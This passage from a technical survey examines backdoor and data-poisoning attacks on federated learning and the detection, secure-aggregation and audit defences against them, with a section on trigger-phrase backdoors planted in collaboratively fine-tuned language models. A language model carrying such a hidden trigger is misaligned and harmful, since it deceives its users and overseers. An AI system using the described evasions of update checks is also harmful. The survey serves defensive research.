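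Lian and colleagues then made the missing comparison, using 875 training runs of image classifiers. Matched runs had the same clients, data and client selection, but differed either in the number of attackers or in how the attackers used the trigger.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Average change in attack success |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker became four or 14 | Every attacker used the complete trigger | +7.5 to +83.4 points |
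| The attackers divided the trigger | The number of attackers and poisoned examples | −16.5 to +18.5 points |

Adding attackers strengthened the attack in every run of every setting. The range for dividing the trigger covers tests in which Lian and colleagues tuned the attackers' training equally for the divided and complete triggers. In earlier tests, they had chosen the length of training to suit the complete trigger, which made the divided trigger trail by up to 56 points on small networks. That gap was as misleading as the original one, which favoured the divided trigger.

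They also recreated the DBA paper's test, in which four attackers each sent one enlarged update. After 100 further rounds with only honest clients, the four attackers using the divided trigger still had a success rate 8.5 points higher than a single attacker who had sent one malicious update, as the original paper would predict. But when the same four attackers used the complete trigger, their success rate was 22.8 points higher than that single attacker's. One attacker who sent four malicious updates came within 6.1 points of the four attackers using the complete trigger, so the number of malicious updates explains most of DBA's reputation.

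On CIFAR-10, the divided trigger ended 9.6 points behind the complete one when its pieces were close together, as in the original attack, but 16.6 points ahead when they were far apart. After training on pieces, the best single piece achieved a median of 86% of the full trigger's success, compared with 19% after training on the complete trigger. The model thus learns several partly working triggers, so a defence could in principle remove the full trigger but leave a piece that still works.

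That did not happen in the repairs Lian and colleagues tried. *Neural Cleanse*, which works out a likely trigger from the finished model and retrains the model to ignore it, weakened the pieces of the trigger along with the full trigger. But it lowered ordinary accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points, and the full trigger still succeeded 12% to 58% of the time. Two other repairs, pruning the network and retraining it on clean data, left the backdoors in place. These results matter for secure aggregation because a server that cannot inspect updates can still try to repair the finished model.

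All these tests used small patterns on images, and all except the runs with defences used plain FedAvg. Each setting had only five repetitions. Lian and colleagues treat as exploratory the runs they added after the main experiment, including those with separated pieces.

### Does skewed data help the attacker?

Skewed data clearly help attackers who want to ruin the whole model. For backdoors the evidence conflicts, even in papers from the same year.

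Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, planted backdoors in language models that ten clients fine-tuned together. Under plain averaging, their detailed results show an average attack success rate of 55.85% at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, their most skewed setting, and 61.82% at 0.5. The attacks therefore succeeded less often when the data were more skewed, although the paper says that skew substantially strengthens them and cites 61.82% as the rate at 0.1. The table gives success rates for their five attacks, one of which, MTBA, uses several triggers.

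| Attack | 0.1 (most skewed) | 0.5 | 10 | 100 | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 55.9% | 61.8% | 67.7% | 72.9% | 66.2% |
| MTBA | 6.3% | 29.3% | 57.6% | 56.1% | 50.0% |
| Average of the other four | 68.2% | 70.0% | 70.3% | 77.1% | 70.2% |

Strong skew therefore weakened the attacks on average, and most of the difference came from MTBA. The other four attacks did about as well in the most skewed setting as with an even split.

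This brings the language-model results close to those in *FedLSG*, where Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. Without a defence, the backdoor succeeded more often on evenly spread data in all four of their comparisons, by 0.8 to 6.8 points. They suggest that a poisoned model influences honest clients more easily when their data is similar, and that diverse clients partly disrupt it.

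*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for image classifiers. On CIFAR-10 without a defence, the average success rate of three attacks rose from 72.7% with evenly split data to 81.9% with skewed data. Nearly all of the increase came from the distributed attack, whose success rate rose from 21.2% to 46.4%. The other two attacks succeeded more than 97% of the time even with evenly split data, so skew could raise their rates only slightly.

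Several differences between the experiments could explain this conflict. Abacha's and Chen's groups varied each client's mix of labels or examples, whereas Zhou's group divided a network into communities, so clients also differed in how their data were connected. The share of malicious clients was 20% in Abacha's tests, up to 40% in Chen's and 60% in Zhou's. When most clients are malicious, the honest ones have little influence, however their data are distributed. Three of Zhou's four comparisons also started from success rates above 80%, which left little room for change.

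Skew could plausibly strengthen or weaken a backdoor. It can leave honest clients without the examples that would correct the backdoor, but it can also make a backdoor learned on one client's data less likely to work on everyone else's. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also found no clear trend for poisoned data in their benchmark of 17 defences. The evidence so far does not support a general rule about how skew affects backdoors in undefended models.

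The effect is much larger when the server tries to filter out bad updates. The next table shows Abacha and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, averaged over three attacks. FoolsGold and AlignIns are detection methods that rely on the direction of updates.

| Defence | Attack success, even | Attack success, skewed | Ordinary accuracy, even | Ordinary accuracy, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 72.7% | 81.9% | 92.2% | 90.1% |
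| FoolsGold | 0.5% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 86.3% |
| AlignIns | 0.3% | 60.7% | 91.0% | 87.6% |
| FLAME | 0.7% | 1.8% | 88.6% | 83.3% |
| FedSurrogate | 0.4% | 1.8% | 91.2% | 87.7% |

AlignIns stopped almost every attack when clients had similar data but failed in most cases when their data differed. FLAME still stopped the attacks when the data were skewed, but with a larger loss of accuracy. Skewed data therefore seem to help backdoor attackers mainly by interfering with the defence.

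### Detection and false alarms

Detection methods differ in what they treat as suspicious:

- Some measure the *size* of updates or the distance between them, as Krum does.
- Others compare *directions*. FoolsGold reduces the weight of clients whose updates resemble each other too closely, because attackers with a common goal may send similar updates. AlignIns also checks the signs of individual parameters.
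- *Clustering* methods such as FLAME group similar updates and keep the largest group.
- Methods with a *reference*, such as FLTrust, compare updates with trusted evidence. FLShield asks participants to test updates on data of their own.

*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains why an update's size and direction are both weak signals of an attack. As training converges, honest updates get smaller, and so does the difference in size between them and malicious ones. An attacker can also change a few parameters without noticeably altering the overall size or direction of its update. Skewed data makes honest updates vary in both.

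Suppose most hospitals send updates close to (1, 0), a children's hospital sends (0.6, 0.8), and an attacker who trains mostly on real scans sends (0.98, −0.2). The cosine similarity with (1, 0) is 0.6 for the children's hospital and 0.98 for the attacker. A server that rejects updates below 0.7 therefore excludes the children's hospital and accepts the attacker's update. A stricter cut-off would exclude more honest hospitals before it excluded the attacker.

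Abacha and colleagues designed FedSurrogate to reduce such false alarms. Backdoors tend to concentrate in a few layers of a network, so the server first finds the layers where the clients' updates differ most. It groups the clients by the direction of their updates on those layers alone and provisionally trusts the largest group. It then checks every client against the average over many rounds, removes suspicious clients from the trusted group and readmits those that looked odd only temporarily. Clients that remain under suspicion still contribute, but the server replaces their suspect layers with those of the most similar trusted client and gives the result 30% of the normal weight.

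The FedSurrogate experiments used 20 clients, four of them malicious, and four image datasets with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. FedSurrogate wrongly flagged 1.1% to 9.1% of honest clients, compared with 31% to 32% for FLAME, the nearest defence that stopped the attacks as reliably. In a typical round, FLAME therefore excluded about five of the 16 honest clients, while FedSurrogate flagged at most one or two. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, average accuracy was 69.8% with plain averaging, 66.7% with FedSurrogate and 56.8% with FLAME. No other method matched FedSurrogate in every setting, although AlignIns also stayed below 10% against two of the three attacks on CIFAR-100.

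FLAME excluded honest clients at almost the same rate on simple digits as on CIFAR-100, which suggests that skewed data was not the only cause. If FLAME kept a bare majority of 11 clients, the nine it excluded would be the four attackers and five of the 16 honest clients (31%), on any dataset. Part of FedSurrogate's advantage may therefore come from how many clients FLAME is set to keep.

FedSurrogate's own rate rose to 16.4% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker poisoned only selected layers, though the backdoor still failed. FedSurrogate also needs a clear majority of honest clients. Attack success stayed below 1.6% with up to 35% malicious clients, but reached 15.3% at 40% and 74.9% at 45%.

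A low average false-positive rate can hide a serious problem for one client, just as average accuracy can. If a defence excluded the same honest client in every round and never flagged the other 15, its false-positive rate would be 6.25%, well within FedSurrogate's range. In a federation of hospitals, the excluded client would probably be the one with the most unusual patients.

Like the robust aggregation rules, all of these methods need individual updates or results computed from them, so a federation that uses ordinary secure aggregation must give up either detection or some privacy.

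### Backdoors in language models

Companies and hospitals can also use federated learning for *instruction tuning*, in which a language model learns from examples of requests and good answers. The attacker adds requests that contain a trigger phrase and pairs them with the answers it wants. Because users write freely, the trigger can be an ordinary phrase about a topic. The hidden behaviour can be a tone, a refusal or a false statement.

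Chen and colleagues tested this with ten clients, four of them malicious, who trained small LoRA additions to language models of about seven billion parameters for 20 rounds. The researchers adapted five known attacks to four different aims. The table shows the range across the five attacks for LLaMA2, an open model from Meta. The last column refers to FedGraph, the researchers' own defence.

| Attacker's aim | FedAvg, no trigger | FedAvg, with trigger | FedGraph, with trigger |
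|---|---|---|---|
| Negative answers | 0–3% | 44–92% | 0% |
| Refusal to answer | 0–1% | 40–91% | 0–18% |
| Wrong sentiment label | 37–51% | 67–74% | 37–46% |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 40–47% | 43–57% | 1–21% |

The first two rows show real backdoors, since the unwanted behaviour almost never appeared without the trigger. In the last row, the model complied with harmful requests almost as often without the trigger as with it, so the attack mostly weakened its safeguards in general, which an ordinary safety test would detect. Results also varied between models. Mistral, another open model, gave negative answers to at most 38% of triggered requests under plain averaging.

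FedGraph looks for clients whose updates are too similar. Honest clients have different texts, so their updates differ, while attackers who share a goal send similar ones. The server builds a network that links clients whose updates point in nearly the same direction, describes each client by its position in the network, and excludes those that do not fit the largest group. In the test with negative answers, it caught 95.5% of the malicious updates and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the honest ones.

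Two older defences did far worse in the same test, with error rates that make them worse than no defence. FLAME caught only 15.9% of the malicious updates and rejected 49.5% of the honest ones. On average, about 3.4 of the four attackers and 3.0 of the six honest clients remain, so the attackers' share of the average rises from 40% without a defence to more than half. FreqFed, which looks for unusual frequency patterns in updates, caught 23.3% of the malicious updates and rejected 51.7% of the honest ones.

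FedGraph's success depends on attackers behaving alike. FoolsGold relies on a similar idea, and the skewed CIFAR-10 tests show how it can fail. FedGraph also became less reliable with strong skew. At a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, it caught 85.3% of malicious updates on average, but only 56.3% for one of the five attacks. The settings also favoured FedGraph, because it looks for a group of at least six of the ten clients, and exactly six were honest.

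Chen and colleagues' results for *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, are a further reason for caution about these experiments. A model that guessed evenly among 1,000 words would score 1,000. The model trained with plain averaging scored about 256,000, which is worse than random guessing from its whole vocabulary, and even FedGraph's scored 353. Either the training had badly damaged the models or the measurement had gone wrong. A backdoor is supposed to leave ordinary behaviour intact, and users would soon notice a model that could no longer produce coherent text.

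When Chen and colleagues added enough noise for a formal privacy guarantee, all five attacks failed completely in the one test they report, but the model began to produce meaningless strings of characters.

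## Experiments with checks on encrypted or hidden updates

Most of the defences tested so far compare clients' updates with one another or with a reference, so the server has to read each update, but under secure aggregation it sees only their sum. In principle, the parties could compute any function securely, including a median or Krum, but the overhead depends heavily on the function.

Masked numbers are easy to add because the masks cancel in the sum, but comparing hidden numbers takes more computation. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) explains why. A program that compares two open numbers can stop at the first digit that differs, but a protocol for hidden numbers must work through every digit, since stopping early would reveal where they differ. Sorting 100 numbers takes at least 525 comparisons in the worst case, so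 a server that sorted 100 clients' values for each of a network's 273,000 parameters would need about 143 million comparisons per round. Krum needs the distances between all 4,950 pairs of clients, and each distance involves every parameter.

Designers have responded by choosing simpler checks, revealing a little more, adding servers, or checking only a sample of the work.

### Limits on the size of hidden updates

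The simplest useful check limits the length of each update and needs no comparison between clients. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) added this check to secure aggregation with one server. For every parameter of its update, each client sends a *commitment*, a sealed value that it cannot change later. It also proves in zero knowledge that the update is within the limit. The server can add the commitments like masked numbers, so it can still compute the sum.

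RoFL requires a proof that each parameter is small, as well as a proof about the sum of squares. Both are needed because the arithmetic is modular, so a large sum can wrap round to a small one. Modulo 101, for instance, the square of 45 is 2,025, which leaves a remainder of 5. With only the proof about the sum, a client could pass off a parameter of 45 as a very small one.

The paper tests such a limit on handwritten digits from 3,383 clients and CIFAR-10 photographs from 100 clients. Without a limit, one attacker could plant a backdoor in one round by enlarging its update 30-fold on the digits and 100-fold on CIFAR-10. A length limit of 4 on the digits and 5 on CIFAR-10 prevented this, even when the attacker used three methods designed for such limits.

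An attacker that took part in every round was harder to stop, and its success depended on which inputs it targeted. For common inputs, such as ordinary 7s, a well-chosen limit kept the attack success rate below 10% throughout training. For rare inputs, the rate reached 50% after 75 rounds when the targets were 7s written in the European style, and after 500 rounds when they were a particular airline's planes in CIFAR-10.

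Suppose 100 clients report in each round, ten are hostile, and no update may be longer than 1. The ten can shift the average by at most 0.1 per round, but over 500 rounds that adds up to 50 if nothing pulls the model back. If honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted inputs, their updates start to oppose the drift, which stops once the 90 honest clients push back by an average of about 0.11 each. Nothing counters the drift for inputs that no honest client has.

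The X-ray with a mark in its corner counts as a rare input. When Lycklama and colleagues added an artificial pattern to common inputs, the backdoor's success rate rose by more than 85 percentage points on the digits and 25 on CIFAR-10. Poisoned data alone also worked on rare inputs, with at least half the success rate of forged updates. A size limit therefore removes much of the advantage of forging an update, but an attacker can still train patiently on false data.

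The limit on update length has to be chosen carefully. On the digits, a limit of 10 was too loose to stop the attack, and 0.1 was so tight that it slowed training. Honest updates also shrink as training proceeds, so a fixed limit becomes looser over time. Lycklama and colleagues had clients report the lengths of their updates and set the limit at 1.5 times the median. A minority of clients reporting false lengths cannot move the median far, so the server can skip verifying the reports. A hospital whose honest updates exceed this limit still has to shorten them.

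The next table gives the time per training round with 48 clients. The third column shows the time with a limit on the update's length. The fourth shows the time with a limit on each parameter, which the server checks only for a random sample.

| Model | Secure aggregation alone | Length limit | Limit per parameter, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 19,000 parameters | 2 s | 131 s | 20 s |
| CIFAR-10, 62,000 parameters | 2 s | 280 s | 38 s |
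| CIFAR-10, 273,000 parameters | 21 s | 2,250 s | 131 s |
| Shakespeare, 818,000 parameters | 881 s | 5,623 s | 1,114 s |

The two largest figures for the length limit are extrapolations. Clients also had to send about 36 times as much data for a length limit and 24 times as much for a limit per parameter. On the Shakespeare model, the sampled check increased the time by only about a quarter, mainly because training was slow. Compressing the updates of the larger CIFAR-10 model cut the time for the length limit to 208 seconds per round, but accuracy fell from 86% to 82%.

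Sampling works because the server picks the parameters after the client has committed to all of them. If at least 0.5% of the parameters break the limit, the chance that a check of about 3,700 random ones misses every violation is below one in 100 million. In the model with 273,000 parameters, those 3,700 are less than 1.5% of the total. But if an attacker changed only one parameter, the same check would miss it more than 98% of the time. Lycklama and colleagues accept this risk because an attack confined to so few parameters would have to be extremely sophisticated.

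### Other checks on one update at a time

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) offers a wider choice of checks. It adapts Prio's proofs to a single server by having the clients verify one another. Each client splits its update and its proof into shares for the other clients, who test the shares and report to the server. Because some clients may lie, the shares include enough redundancy for the server to correct false reports, provided that fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious.

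The server can apply any public test that looks at one update at a time. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues try limits on an update's length and its distance from a trusted update, and two tests of direction. If an update fails, the server drops it and continues the round. They point out that in RoFL one invalid update spoils the whole sum, so an attacker could halt training by failing the check in every round.

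With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, a round on MNIST digits took 2.4 seconds, and the model was as accurate as one trained without an attack. This speed depends on compressing each update to 1,000 numbers. For a CIFAR-10 network with 273,000 parameters, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues kept 10,000 numbers. A round then took 20.5 seconds, each client exchanged 132 megabytes, and the model was about 7% less accurate than when the same test ran on open updates. The data exchanged grows in proportion to the length of the update, so without compression each client would exchange roughly 3.6 gigabytes per round.

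The tests also need a public dataset to set their thresholds. The experiments used 10,000 examples from the training set, which is a favourable choice, as it was for FLTrust. EIFFeL guarantees to include every honest client, but this assumes that honest updates pass the test. According to the paper, a client whose update would fail has no incentive to take part in that round. The children's hospital would therefore drop out without any breach of the protocol.

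### Differential privacy and groups of attackers

Privacy tools generally do nothing against poisoning, but differential privacy is a partial exception. It caps the length of each client's update and adds noise, which limits how much any one client can change the model, even if that client's data is false.

Consider *pure* differential privacy, in which $\delta = 0$. Let $D$ be a federation with $k$ attackers and $D'$ the same federation without them. Taking the attackers away one at a time changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ each time, so for every set $R$ of results

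$$P(A(D) \in R) \le e^{k\varepsilon}\, P(A(D') \in R)$$

Suppose $\varepsilon = 1$ and the trained model would have a 1% probability of misreading a certain scan without an attack. One attacker can raise this to at most 2.7%, two to 7.4% and four to 55%. With five, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Ten attackers can multiply the probability by up to $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so the guarantee covers only outcomes that would otherwise be rarer than one in 22,000. Setting $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would reduce the factor for ten attackers to 2.7, but would require about ten times as much noise.

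When $\delta$ is not zero, it grows too. It becomes

$$\delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}$$

which for $\varepsilon = 1$ and ten attackers is about 12,800 times the original value. These are worst-case bounds, and real attackers may achieve much less.

The drift example shows why the number of attackers matters. Suppose noise shifts the average by about 0.2 in each round. These random shifts partly cancel, so after 500 rounds they add up to only about 4.5. One attacker pushing steadily by 0.01 per round moves the average by 5 over the same period, which is hard to tell from the noise. Ten attackers doing the same move it by 50, far more than the noise does.

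Under secure aggregation, the server cannot shorten updates it cannot see, so it relies on clients to shorten their own, which an attacker won't do. Differential privacy therefore limits hostile clients only if something like RoFL enforces the length limit. Some noise may also help against rare-input backdoors, which depend on the model memorising unusual examples, but Lycklama and colleagues warn that it can reduce accuracy and fairness. A model needs the same ability to memorise unusual examples when it learns from the only hospital with cases of a rare disease.

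### Comparing updates without revealing them

Checking each update separately does not show how updates vary across clients, so attackers can evade the check by staying within its limit. The server can recover some of this information with little overhead by computing a secure sum for each group of clients and applying a robust rule to the group averages, as in bucketing.

Group size determines both privacy and robustness. With 100 clients in ten groups of ten, each update is hidden among nine others. Three attackers can spoil at most three groups, which a median of the ten group averages can tolerate. But ten attackers placed at random would leave only about 3.3 groups clean on average. With the same ten attackers, pairs would leave at least 40 of 50 groups clean, but each update would be hidden behind only one other, and a client whose partner worked with the server would have no privacy.

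The geometric median offers another route, because sums are enough to approximate it. Starting from a guess $y$, the server repeatedly replaces it with

$$y \leftarrow \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\lVert x_i - y \rVert}$$

Each client can compute its own weight $w_i$, and secure aggregation can supply both sums. In the example where five honest clients send 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 and two attackers send 40 and 50, the mean is 15.7. The first step lowers the result to 10.1 and the second to 8.2, and further steps would move it closer to the geometric median of 5. Every step requires another secure sum, so in practice a server would stop early and accept an approximation. An attacker could also report a false weight.

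Hou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PriRoAgg*, deal with false claims by requiring proofs. Clients share out their updates among themselves in coded pieces and prove that they computed the required statistic correctly. The server learns only a total,

$$\sum_i \phi(x_i)$$

for a function $\phi$ that suits the chosen rule. Hou and colleagues call this *aggregated privacy*. It is stricter than what earlier systems achieved. A secure version of Multi-Krum called BREA, for example, reveals the distance between every pair of updates, which could help a curious server reconstruct them. BREA is also slow: with 250 clients, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found that EIFFeL was 18.5 times faster.

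One version of PriRoAgg uses the geometric median. Another, aimed at backdoors, has clients vote on whether to raise or lower each parameter. $\phi$ returns the update and its signs, so the server learns how many clients' updates would raise a parameter and how many would lower it. If the larger group reaches a threshold, the server applies the summed change. Otherwise it applies the change in reverse. With ten clients and a threshold of eight, a six-to-four vote would reverse the change.

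The paper's threshold is one more than the number of malicious clients the system should withstand. Under the paper's formula, that seems too low to have any effect, because the larger side of the vote always contains at least half of the clients and so reaches the threshold as long as attackers are a minority. A higher threshold would reverse some changes, but it would also reverse those on which honest hospitals disagree because their patients differ.

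*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) supports more rules, including Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust. It uses several servers, at least one of which must be honest. The servers jointly create a secret random number that none of them knows. Each client multiplies its update by this number in encrypted form, so that only all the servers together can decrypt the result. The servers calculate distances between the encrypted updates and decrypt only those distances, which the random number still disguises. The servers can then sort the distances as ordinary numbers, which avoids slow comparisons on encrypted values. Kasyap and colleagues report running times up to 100 times shorter than Prio's and up to ten times shorter than those of ELSA, a two-server system with length limits.

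The method gains this speed by giving up some privacy. If the true distances are 2, 3 and 10 and the secret factor is 7, the servers receive 14, 21 and 70. These values reveal the order of the distances and that the third is five times the first, but not the distances themselves. PRoVeFL also adds random amounts, but these must be too small to change the order, so the ratios stay almost the same.

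The system's commitments look like a more serious weakness. As the paper describes them, each client publishes $g^u$ for every parameter $u$ of its update, where $g$ is public and no randomness is added. Recovering $u$ from $g^u$ is infeasible when $u$ has a huge range of possible values, but a model parameter has few, and anyone can try them all. RoFL's server uses this kind of search to read its final sums, and recovers 262,000 values in 0.39 seconds. Adding random numbers to the commitments, as RoFL does, would prevent others from recovering a client's parameters this way.

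None of these designs improves the underlying aggregation rule. Attackers whose updates stay at the edge of the honest range mislead Krum or the geometric median as much when the computation is perfectly private as when it is open.

### Proving that the server excluded outliers as agreed

A client may also doubt the server, which might leave out a competitor's update and claim that the update was an outlier. Lesaignoux and colleagues designed a protocol in which the server must prove that it followed the agreed exclusion rule.

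Clients scale their updates to the same length before they send them, and the server adds them up to get a reference $\bar{w}$. It then excludes every client $i$ whose update $w_i$ has a cosine similarity to $\bar{w}$ below a threshold $\tau$, and averages the rest. The rule avoids sorting altogether. It also avoids division and square roots, which are awkward to prove, because a client passes exactly when

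$$\langle \bar{w}, w_i \rangle \ge 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \langle \bar{w}, w_i \rangle^2 \ge \tau^2\,\lVert \bar{w} \rVert^2\,\lVert w_i \rVert^2$$

Clients publish commitments to their updates. The server publishes zero-knowledge proofs that it computed the similarities correctly, applied the threshold and averaged the right updates. Any outsider can check these proofs without learning any client's update or which clients were excluded.

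Lesaignoux and colleagues tested the rule on handwriting, tweets and an artificial dataset, with 20 or 30 clients and six attacks. Its accuracy averaged 2.7 percentage points below that of FedAvg without an attack. The coordinate-wise median was 2.8 points below and Krum 4.1, even though Krum was given the true number of attackers. The rule's 0.1-point lead over the median is well within the variation between settings. The group's earlier method, which is impractical to prove, was only 1.8 points below, so restricting the rule to easily provable steps lowered accuracy by about one point. The six attacks included label flipping and the hidden attack of Baruch and colleagues, but no backdoor.

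At the scale tested, the server could generate the proofs within minutes, and they took up hundreds of megabytes. Proving time and proof size both grow with the number of clients times the number of parameters. These demands may be acceptable for a few hospitals that train over several weeks.

The protocol protects clients against a server that cheats, but its main concession on privacy is that the server receives every update in plain form. The proofs hide the updates only from other clients and outside auditors.

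An exclusion can be correct under the protocol and still be harmful. Suppose nine hospitals send (1, 0) and the children's hospital sends (0.6, 0.8), which has a similarity of 0.66 to the sum. At the threshold of 0.903 used in the paper's timing tests, the server would have to exclude the children's hospital's update, and the proof would certify that the exclusion was correct. The hospital could not find out, because the protocol hides exclusions even from the excluded clients so that attackers cannot use them to tune their updates.

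### Replaying a sample of the training

A proof of the entire local training, as in Helen, would rule out forged updates, but it still takes a great deal of computation for neural networks. *OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) checks only a random sample of the work. Clients commit to their training data at the start and to their computed gradient in every round. A committee recomputes a random sample of these gradients from the committed data and compares the results with the committed gradients. It does this inside a multiparty computation, so it never sees the data. A client that fails the comparison loses a deposit.

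Honest results do not match exactly, because graphics processors and multiparty protocols round numbers differently. Su and colleagues measured the usual differences in a trial run and rejected anything well beyond them. For BERT, a language model, a 20-step trial set the tolerance too tight, so the check rejected 32.4% of honest steps on longer texts. With a 100-step trial, it rejected no honest steps in any of the four settings tested.

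They then submitted reused, reversed and enlarged gradients, and gradients computed with false labels. None of these attacks succeeded. They also designed an attack with knowledge of the check, which searches for a gradient that passes it and turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. The table gives this attack's highest success rate for three models, and includes the checks from RoFL and EIFFeL, which Su and colleagues reimplemented without the cryptography.

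| Check | LeNet (images) | BERT | Qwen3 (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 35% |
| RoFL, length limit | 90.5% | 33.5% | 7% |
| RoFL, limit per parameter | 99.5% | 37.5% | 32% |
| EIFFeL, distance from a trusted update | 89.5% | 32% | 7% |
| OPFL, every gradient audited | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The comparison puts size limits at a disadvantage because the attack applies the false gradient to the model by itself. In a federation, the server would first average it with other clients' gradients, and a size limit is meant to keep one client's share of that average small.

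OPFL's 0% also assumes that the committee audits every gradient in the test. The paper's other main figure, a 98.6-fold speed-up over running everything inside multiparty computation, assumes that the committee audits only 1% of gradients. It comes from a separate estimate of running time for five clients, a small image classifier and 1,000 rounds. Checking all 5,000 gradients would take about 1,920 seconds and checking 1% about 19.5 seconds, so almost all of the speed-up comes from checking fewer gradients.

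The two figures therefore do not describe the same system in operation. If the committee audits each gradient with probability $p$, it catches a client that cheats $k$ times at least once with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

| Audit rate | 1 false gradient | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99.997% |

At a checking rate of 1%, a single enlarged update like that of Bagdasaryan and colleagues would get through 99 times out of 100, and one is enough to plant a backdoor. The deposit is supposed to make up for the low checking rate. Su and colleagues calculate how large it must be to deter a client that skips training to save computing time, but someone who wants a hospital's classifier to overlook pneumonia may be willing to lose the money.

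Size limits and random audits could compensate for each other's weaknesses. A size limit forces an attacker to spread its forgery over many rounds, and a 10% audit rate would almost certainly catch an attacker that submitted 75 forged updates. But a patient attacker can avoid forgery altogether by committing to mislabelled or marked scans and training on them as prescribed, and every audit will confirm its gradients. OPFL's test with false labels did not cover this case, because its attacker had committed to the correct labels. Su and colleagues explicitly exclude data poisoning and refer to robust aggregation as a complement, which again requires comparing hidden updates.

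### Poisoned data inside fully secure training

Some systems go further than federated learning and run all training inside a multiparty computation. The data owners send encrypted records to a few servers, and nobody sees any data, gradient or intermediate model. An owner then has no update to forge, but can still contribute false records, which nobody can inspect.

Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea proposed a remedy in *SafeNet* (2022). Each owner trains a separate model on its own data, and the secure computation combines the models' answers by majority vote. In their experiments, backdoors were much less successful than against one model trained on everyone's data. The method was also much faster, because the owners train outside the slow secure protocol.

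The protection comes from majority voting. If two of ten hospitals are corrupt, the answer on a marked scan is still correct if at least six of the eight honest models get it right, because at most four votes can then be wrong. Training for longer doesn't help the attacker, because each corrupt hospital still has only one vote. But the hospitals no longer learn from one another's records. If only the children's hospital's model can diagnose children correctly, the other nine will outvote it. A small hospital's model may also be too inaccurate for its vote to help.

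*UTrace* (2024), by Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, traces a wrong answer that someone has already noticed back to the owners of the training data behind it. It finds the records that pushed the model towards that answer by comparing each record's gradient with the gradient for the misread input at several stages of training. It then adds up the scores of each owner's most relevant records and ranks the owners, all inside the secure computation. The ranking shows whose data caused the error but not whether the owner intended it, so it could identify the hospital with the swapped labels as easily as an attacker, which is useful for finding honest mistakes. However, tracing can begin only after someone finds a scan that the model misreads, which is unlikely when the trigger is hidden.

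### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware avoids much of the overhead of these protocols. If clients encrypt their updates for a sealed part of the server's processor, the program inside can decrypt them, then sort and compare them as ordinary numbers. Krum or a trimmed mean then runs at close to normal speed, and the operator sees only the result. Lesaignoux and colleagues mention SEAR, a robust aggregation scheme of this kind. The hardware can also certify which rule the server ran, and on a client's machine it can certify the training program.

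In exchange, everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the seal, whereas cryptographic protocols rely on mathematical assumptions. The certificate covers the program but not the records a client feeds into it, so a sealed processor will still run the training program correctly on swapped labels and marked scans. A robust rule also produces the same errors inside the seal as outside it, such as excluding an honest hospital with unusual patients.

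## What is known from deployed systems

The cryptographic checks in the previous section come mostly from prototypes. Companies and hospitals that run federated learning document their privacy protections in detail, but the defences they have disclosed against bad updates are simpler. These mainly limit who can take part and how much weight each participant gets.

### Google's keyboard

In 2023, each training round for Gboard used hundreds to thousands of phones. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage et al., 2023), a team separate from the keyboard's developers ran the aggregation service. The service combined updates as soon as they arrived, kept no log of them and gave nobody access to individual ones. Each phone also sent a token that let the service check that the phone was a genuine device and not a botnet. The service discarded the token and the phone's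 IP address before aggregation.

The token makes it harder to enrol thousands of fake phones, but it does not check what the owner of a genuine phone types. The white paper describes plain averaging, with no rule for filtering out unusual updates.

Differential privacy provided some protection. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports on more than twenty language models trained with it. Two also used secure aggregation, which made training notably slower. For British English, the team limited the length of each update to 5 and required at least 6,500 phones per round. A phone that obeyed the limit could therefore move the average by less than 0.001, and the noise on each parameter was about seven times as large as that shift. Phones also took part rarely. In one US English model, no phone joined more than seven of the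 2,800 rounds.

However, the phone itself applied the length limit. In the published algorithms, the client's program shortens the update, and Xu and colleagues state their privacy guarantee only for "well-behaved clients". A hacked phone could skip the shortening, so the limit was only as reliable as the check that the phone was genuine. With secure aggregation, the arithmetic had to allow for 6,500 honest phones all sending their largest permitted values, and one hacked phone could have used that whole range.

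The number of phones an attacker needs also depends on the language. Xu and colleagues estimate that about 16.6 million devices were available for Brazilian Portuguese and 0.83 million for European Portuguese. To fill about 65 of the 6,500 places in each round, an attacker would need around 166,000 phones for Brazilian Portuguese and 8,300 for European Portuguese.

Google's newest system closes part of this gap by collecting encrypted training examples and training on them inside trusted hardware. The whole differentially private training loop runs on the server, so a hacked phone can no longer skip the length limit. All the examples also arrive before training starts. Daly and colleagues describe a Japanese model for which 17.8 million phones uploaded data in about six days. The server then ran 3,000 rounds with 6,500 uploads each, so it used each upload about 1.1 times on average.

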